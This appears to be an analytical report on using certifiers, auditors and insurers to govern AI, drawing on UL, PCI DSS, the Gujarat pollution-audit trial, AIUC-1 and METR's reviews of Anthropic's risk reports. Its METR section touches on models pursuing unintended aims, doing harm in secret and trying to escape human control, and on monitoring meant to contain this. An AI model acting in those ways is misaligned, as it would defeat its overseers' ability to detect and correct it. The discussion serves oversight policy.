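Suppose a fire would cost an insurer $50,000, and the yearly chance of one is 2% with ordinary wiring and 1% with tested wiring. Expected claims are then $1,000 a year with ordinary wiring and $500 with tested wiring, so the insurer can offer a discount of up to $500 for tested wiring and be no worse off. If tested wiring costs the owner an extra $300 a year, the full discount makes it worth buying. This discount is the reward for conforming in the adoption rule.

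The evidence that UL itself reduced losses is weaker than its reputation suggests. Fire deaths fell steeply in the United States during the twentieth century, but building codes, fire brigades and smoke alarms all contributed, and there is no comparison group of cities without UL. One clear strength of the arrangement was that manufacturers, who paid for the tests, gained little by going to a laxer laboratory unless insurers accepted its mark, and insurers lost money if they relied on a meaningless mark.

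### The card networks' security standard

Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks issued the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in December 2004. Among other things, it requires anyone who handles card numbers to encrypt them when sending them over public networks, limit who can see them and test their own defences.

When thieves steal card numbers from a shop and make counterfeit cards, the bank that issued the real cards usually refunds the customers and replaces the cards. Card networks such as Visa use contracts to send this cost back to the shop, which would otherwise lose little. Visa charges the shop's bank, and the bank collects the money from the shop. After thieves broke into the systems of Genesco, an American shoe retailer, in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's two banks more than $13 million, and the banks passed the bill on to Genesco. Genesco sued Visa,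 denying that it had broken the standard. A bank can also stop processing a shop's card payments, which few shops would survive.

Compliance has been patchy despite these severe penalties. Verizon, whose consultants assess companies against the standard, found that 55.4% were fully compliant at an interim check in 2016 and only 27.9% in 2019. Companies apparently prepared for the annual assessment and then failed to stay compliant. Large merchants hire their own assessor from an approved list, while most small ones fill in a questionnaire about themselves. Thieves stole about 130 million card numbers from Heartland, a payment processor that had passed its assessment before it announced the breach in 2009.

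A Visa executive said that year that no company had been compliant at the time of its breach. This is weak evidence for the standard, because an investigator can nearly always find some control that wasn't working after a breach. The claim doesn't show how often compliant companies avoid breaches that others suffer.

The evidence is better for a simpler rule from the same networks. From October 2015, when someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a US shop without a chip reader, the shop's side generally bore the loss instead of the issuing bank. Visa reported that by December 2017 counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers had fallen 76% in two years. Total losses fell by less because some criminals moved to online fraud, which chips do not prevent. Compliance can be checked without hiring an assessor, because the payment record shows whether the terminal read the chip.

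### The friendliest certifier that buyers believe

*A Model of Forum Shopping* (Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, 2006) explains how a seller chooses its certifier. Buyers cannot see how good the product is, but a certifier can find out. Certifiers differ in how much weight they give to the seller's interests, and buyers know which ones are lenient. The seller picks the most lenient certifier whose approval will still persuade buyers.

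In a simplified version with invented numbers, a product is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 10, and buyers want an average of at least 7. If a certifier approves everything at or above a pass mark *t*, the average quality of approved products is:

**(t + 10) / 2**

| Pass mark | Average quality of approved products | Do buyers buy? | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | No | 80% |
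| 4 | 7 | Yes | 60% |
| 7 | 8.5 | Yes | 30% |

The seller chooses the certifier with a pass mark of 4. Half of the products this certifier approves have a quality below 7, and buyers would reject those if they knew the quality. They buy anyway because the better products raise the average.

The seller can also use an easier certifier if it offers buyers a concession. A price cut worth 1 to buyers lowers the average they accept to 6, so a pass mark of 2 is enough. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested the model in 2007 on the rules of nearly 60 standards bodies. Bodies friendlier to a technology's sponsors asked for fewer concessions, such as cheap patent licences, as the model predicts.

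The model is fairly reassuring about products whose faults harm their buyers, but much less so about AI safety, because the people harmed may not be customers. Buyers who only want a useful AI model will accept a safety certificate with a very low pass mark. They may also not know the pass mark, since few customers can tell a thorough evaluation from a shallow one.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

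Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested what happens when industrial plants no longer choose their own auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

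The trial, published in 2013, covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left the others under the old ones. The new rules changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
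- Staff from engineering colleges revisited some of the plants, without warning the auditors, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, while repeat measurements found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

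The trial introduced the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The package might also not work where the regulator ignores the reports. Gujarat's regulator sometimes closed plants with very high readings, which helps explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. The regulator adopted random assignment for its own scheme in 2015.

### Certificates for AI

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, a company chooses and pays the body that certifies it, as in Gujarat's old scheme. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers, and a certifier that passes everyone risks losing its accreditation. But, as with ISO 14001, the auditor checks procedures, so there is no equivalent of re-measuring a chimney's emissions to check the auditor's work.

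AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, is closer to what UL does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that arranges insurance, launched it in 2025. Companies must put their agents through technical tests, such as whether an attacker can make an agent leak customers' data, and repeat the tests every quarter to keep the certificate. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, while ISO may take five years to revise one of its standards.

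AIUC has mixed incentives. If insurers lose money on certified agents, they will stop trusting the certificate, and AIUC will have little to sell. But in the short run, AIUC earns more if more companies pass. UL's founders had already paid for fires for years, whereas insurers do not yet have enough AI claims to tell whether an AIUC-1 certificate helps predict losses.

### What insurers cover and what they need

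Trout and colleagues report that the great majority of the risk from AI agents is still insured unintentionally, through "silent coverage" in ordinary cyber and liability policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. Under these policies, a company with riskier agents pays the same premium as one with safer agents, so insurance doesn't reward companies for conforming to a safety standard. Underwriters may not realise how much risk they have taken on. Nearly half of those surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought that their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

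Insurers have begun to withdraw from covering generative AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude it from general liability cover. These exclusions protect insurers, but they put pressure on a developer only if customers or lenders insist that someone be insured.

Policies written for AI do more to encourage safety. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's for losses from AI tools whose performance declines. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time when the insurer assessed it and later drops to 85%, the policy can pay for the resulting losses. The insurer therefore has to measure the chatbot's performance before covering it.

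Higher premiums can also change what customers do. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes owners of commercial buildings who fitted new roofs after insurers raised prices in areas prone to natural disasters. It also notes that cyber insurers turn away companies with poor security. To influence AI companies in these ways, an insurer needs to be able to recognise which safety measures reduce risk.

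Insurers usually judge risk from past claims, but AI changes too fast for that. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the oldest claims in a three-year record would involve agents whose longest tasks were about one five-hundredth as long as today's. They suggest that insurers use test results in place of claims data and base prices on an agent's design and safeguards. They want standards to set specific technical requirements, as UL's do, and accredited auditors to produce reports that an underwriter can use directly. Insurers could then treat conformity as one sign of a good risk, or refuse cover without it.

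One proposal is for insurers to share records of incidents, since no single company sees enough of them. The precedent is the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied old malpractice claims together to find out what had gone wrong. Its findings helped bring about a sharp fall in deaths from anaesthesia, and insurance became easier to get.

These proposals come from people with a stake in the outcome. The lead author works for AIUC, and the other authors include employees of insurers, brokers and AI developers. Even so, the report openly acknowledges what insurers don't know, and an insurer probably couldn't price coverage for AI agents without something like the tests and shared records it describes.

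### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed public outside checks on frontier models come from METR, which has been reviewing Anthropic's claims about how dangerous its models are. In early 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from models that automate research.

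Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argues, roughly, that the models probably cannot do much harm in secret, that Anthropic would probably have noticed severe and general misalignment, and that its monitoring would probably limit the damage from milder kinds. Anthropic put the risk of catastrophic harm at "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

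*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's opinion on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

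Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but could not confirm that it described the models and monitoring accurately or completely. But the internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

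A company's safeguards can work very differently in practice than on paper. According to The Next Web's article, the biological weapons filters Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4 did not run on contractors' conversations with its models until April 2026, eleven months later. Anthropic disclosed the failure itself in the August report. A reviewer who saw only the company's documents would otherwise have had little chance of finding it.

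METR had better access for its next assessment, published on 5 November, and saw extensive non-public data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers cannot judge this for themselves because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

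Future reviews should be harder for Anthropic to control. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR researchers would get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. Anthropic has given up its veto and can demand redactions only in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

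Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that similar ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. METR therefore has to judge an argument, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could take a measurement with an instrument and compare it with a legal limit.

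The table sets these arrangements beside the Gujarat trial.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Who repeats the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Nobody, as a rule |
| Gujarat, new rules | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering college staff |
| PCI DSS, large merchants | The merchant, from an approved list | The merchant | Investigators, after a breach |
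| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company | The company | Accreditation bodies, by reviewing the certifier's work |
| METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | METR | Nobody, as a rule |

METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 without payment before the model's September release, so it had no fee to lose. But it had access to the model for only ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the published summary. METR also says the work did not aim to verify whether Anthropic was complying with its own thresholds.

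METR still depends on Anthropic for access, which a developer can withhold more quietly than it can cancel a contract. Anthropic was already working with METR when it refused the UK AI Security Institute early access to Mythos 5.1, which worried officials in London, as Ticong reported. However, METR has published several conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic, and auditors in Gujarat rarely did the same under the old rules. The larger weakness is that METR can embarrass Anthropic but cannot stop it from releasing a model.

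### Licensed private overseers

Governments could give private checkers more authority. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments license several private bodies to set rules for AI developers and certify those that comply. Joining would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain protection against lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. An earlier proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark goes further. Governments would set the outcomes they want and require companies to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator.

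Ball argues for trying several approaches to oversight, because a single government regulator would adapt too slowly and nobody yet knows which approach works best. Under Ball's proposal, overseers would regulate companies rather than individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly. An overseer could also pass safety information between competitors who might break antitrust law by sharing it directly.

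Developers may shop for the most lenient overseer. Under Ball's plan, the government would audit the overseers regularly and could revoke the licence of one that negligently ignored violations. Developers would also lose their legal protection if they behaved recklessly or deceitfully. These safeguards require a government agency that can tell good oversight from bad, but one reason for using private bodies is that the government lacks this expertise.

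Legal protection also changes which certifier a seller would choose in Lerner and Tirole's model. A seller normally needs one that buyers believe. If every licensed overseer gives the same protection from lawsuits, a developer can choose the most lenient one even if no customer takes its certificate seriously. In the worked example, buyers force the seller to accept a pass mark of 4, but a developer that mainly wants legal protection would choose an overseer with a pass mark of 2 if the government licensed one. The safety standard would then depend in practice on what the government requires of the overseers it licenses.

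The Gujarat trial suggests assigning overseers at random and paying them from a common fund. That would stop developers from shopping for lenient overseers, but it would also end most of the competition between overseers that Ball hopes to learn from. As a compromise, developers could choose their overseer while the government picked a second one at random to repeat part of the first one's work. Comparing their results would soon expose an overseer that kept passing what others failed.

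The plan could also give insurers less reason to demand precautions. They demand them because they expect to pay claims, and a developer that nobody can sue over misuse has fewer claims to insure against. If a lenient overseer replaced a strict insurer, safety could get worse even though more developers held certificates.

### Rare catastrophes

Insurers are good at pricing losses that are frequent and limited. If 1,000 companies each have a 2% chance per year of a $1 million claim from a faulty AI agent, their insurer can expect about 20 claims a year. If a safety standard halves the risk, 1,000 companies that follow it will make about 10, and after two or three years the difference will be clear enough to justify a discount.

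Now suppose a frontier model has a 1-in-500 chance per year of causing $100 billion in damage, and a stricter standard would reduce that to 1 in 1,000. The fair premium would fall from $200 million to $100 million a year, so an insurer would want to know whether the standard works. It could not learn this from experience, because the chance of 20 years without a catastrophe is 96% at the higher risk and 98% at the lower one. It would have to rely on tests and expert judgement, and would face all the difficulties that METR has had.

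AI accidents may also hit many customers at once. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of the large models that other products build on, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of companies in the same week. Insuring many customers would then no longer spread the risk. Insurers might withdraw just as businesses needed them, as they did with terrorism cover after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Trout and colleagues estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it led insurers to withdraw and economic activity slowed as a result.

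For these risks they suggest government backstops, special liability rules and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs. A bond may pay too little or nothing if the terms that trigger payment do not match the actual damage. Backstops and bonds can compensate victims, but they do little to prevent accidents unless their price depends on the developer's precautions.

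They also suggest a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers, which could do more to prevent accidents. American nuclear operators have one that covers damage to their plants and takes the assessments of the industry's safety institute into account. Each member has a reason to care about the others' safety because it shares their losses. But there are dozens of nuclear plants in the United States and only a handful of frontier developers. Those developers would have to let direct competitors examine their most valuable secrets, and a large enough accident could bankrupt the mutual along with its members.
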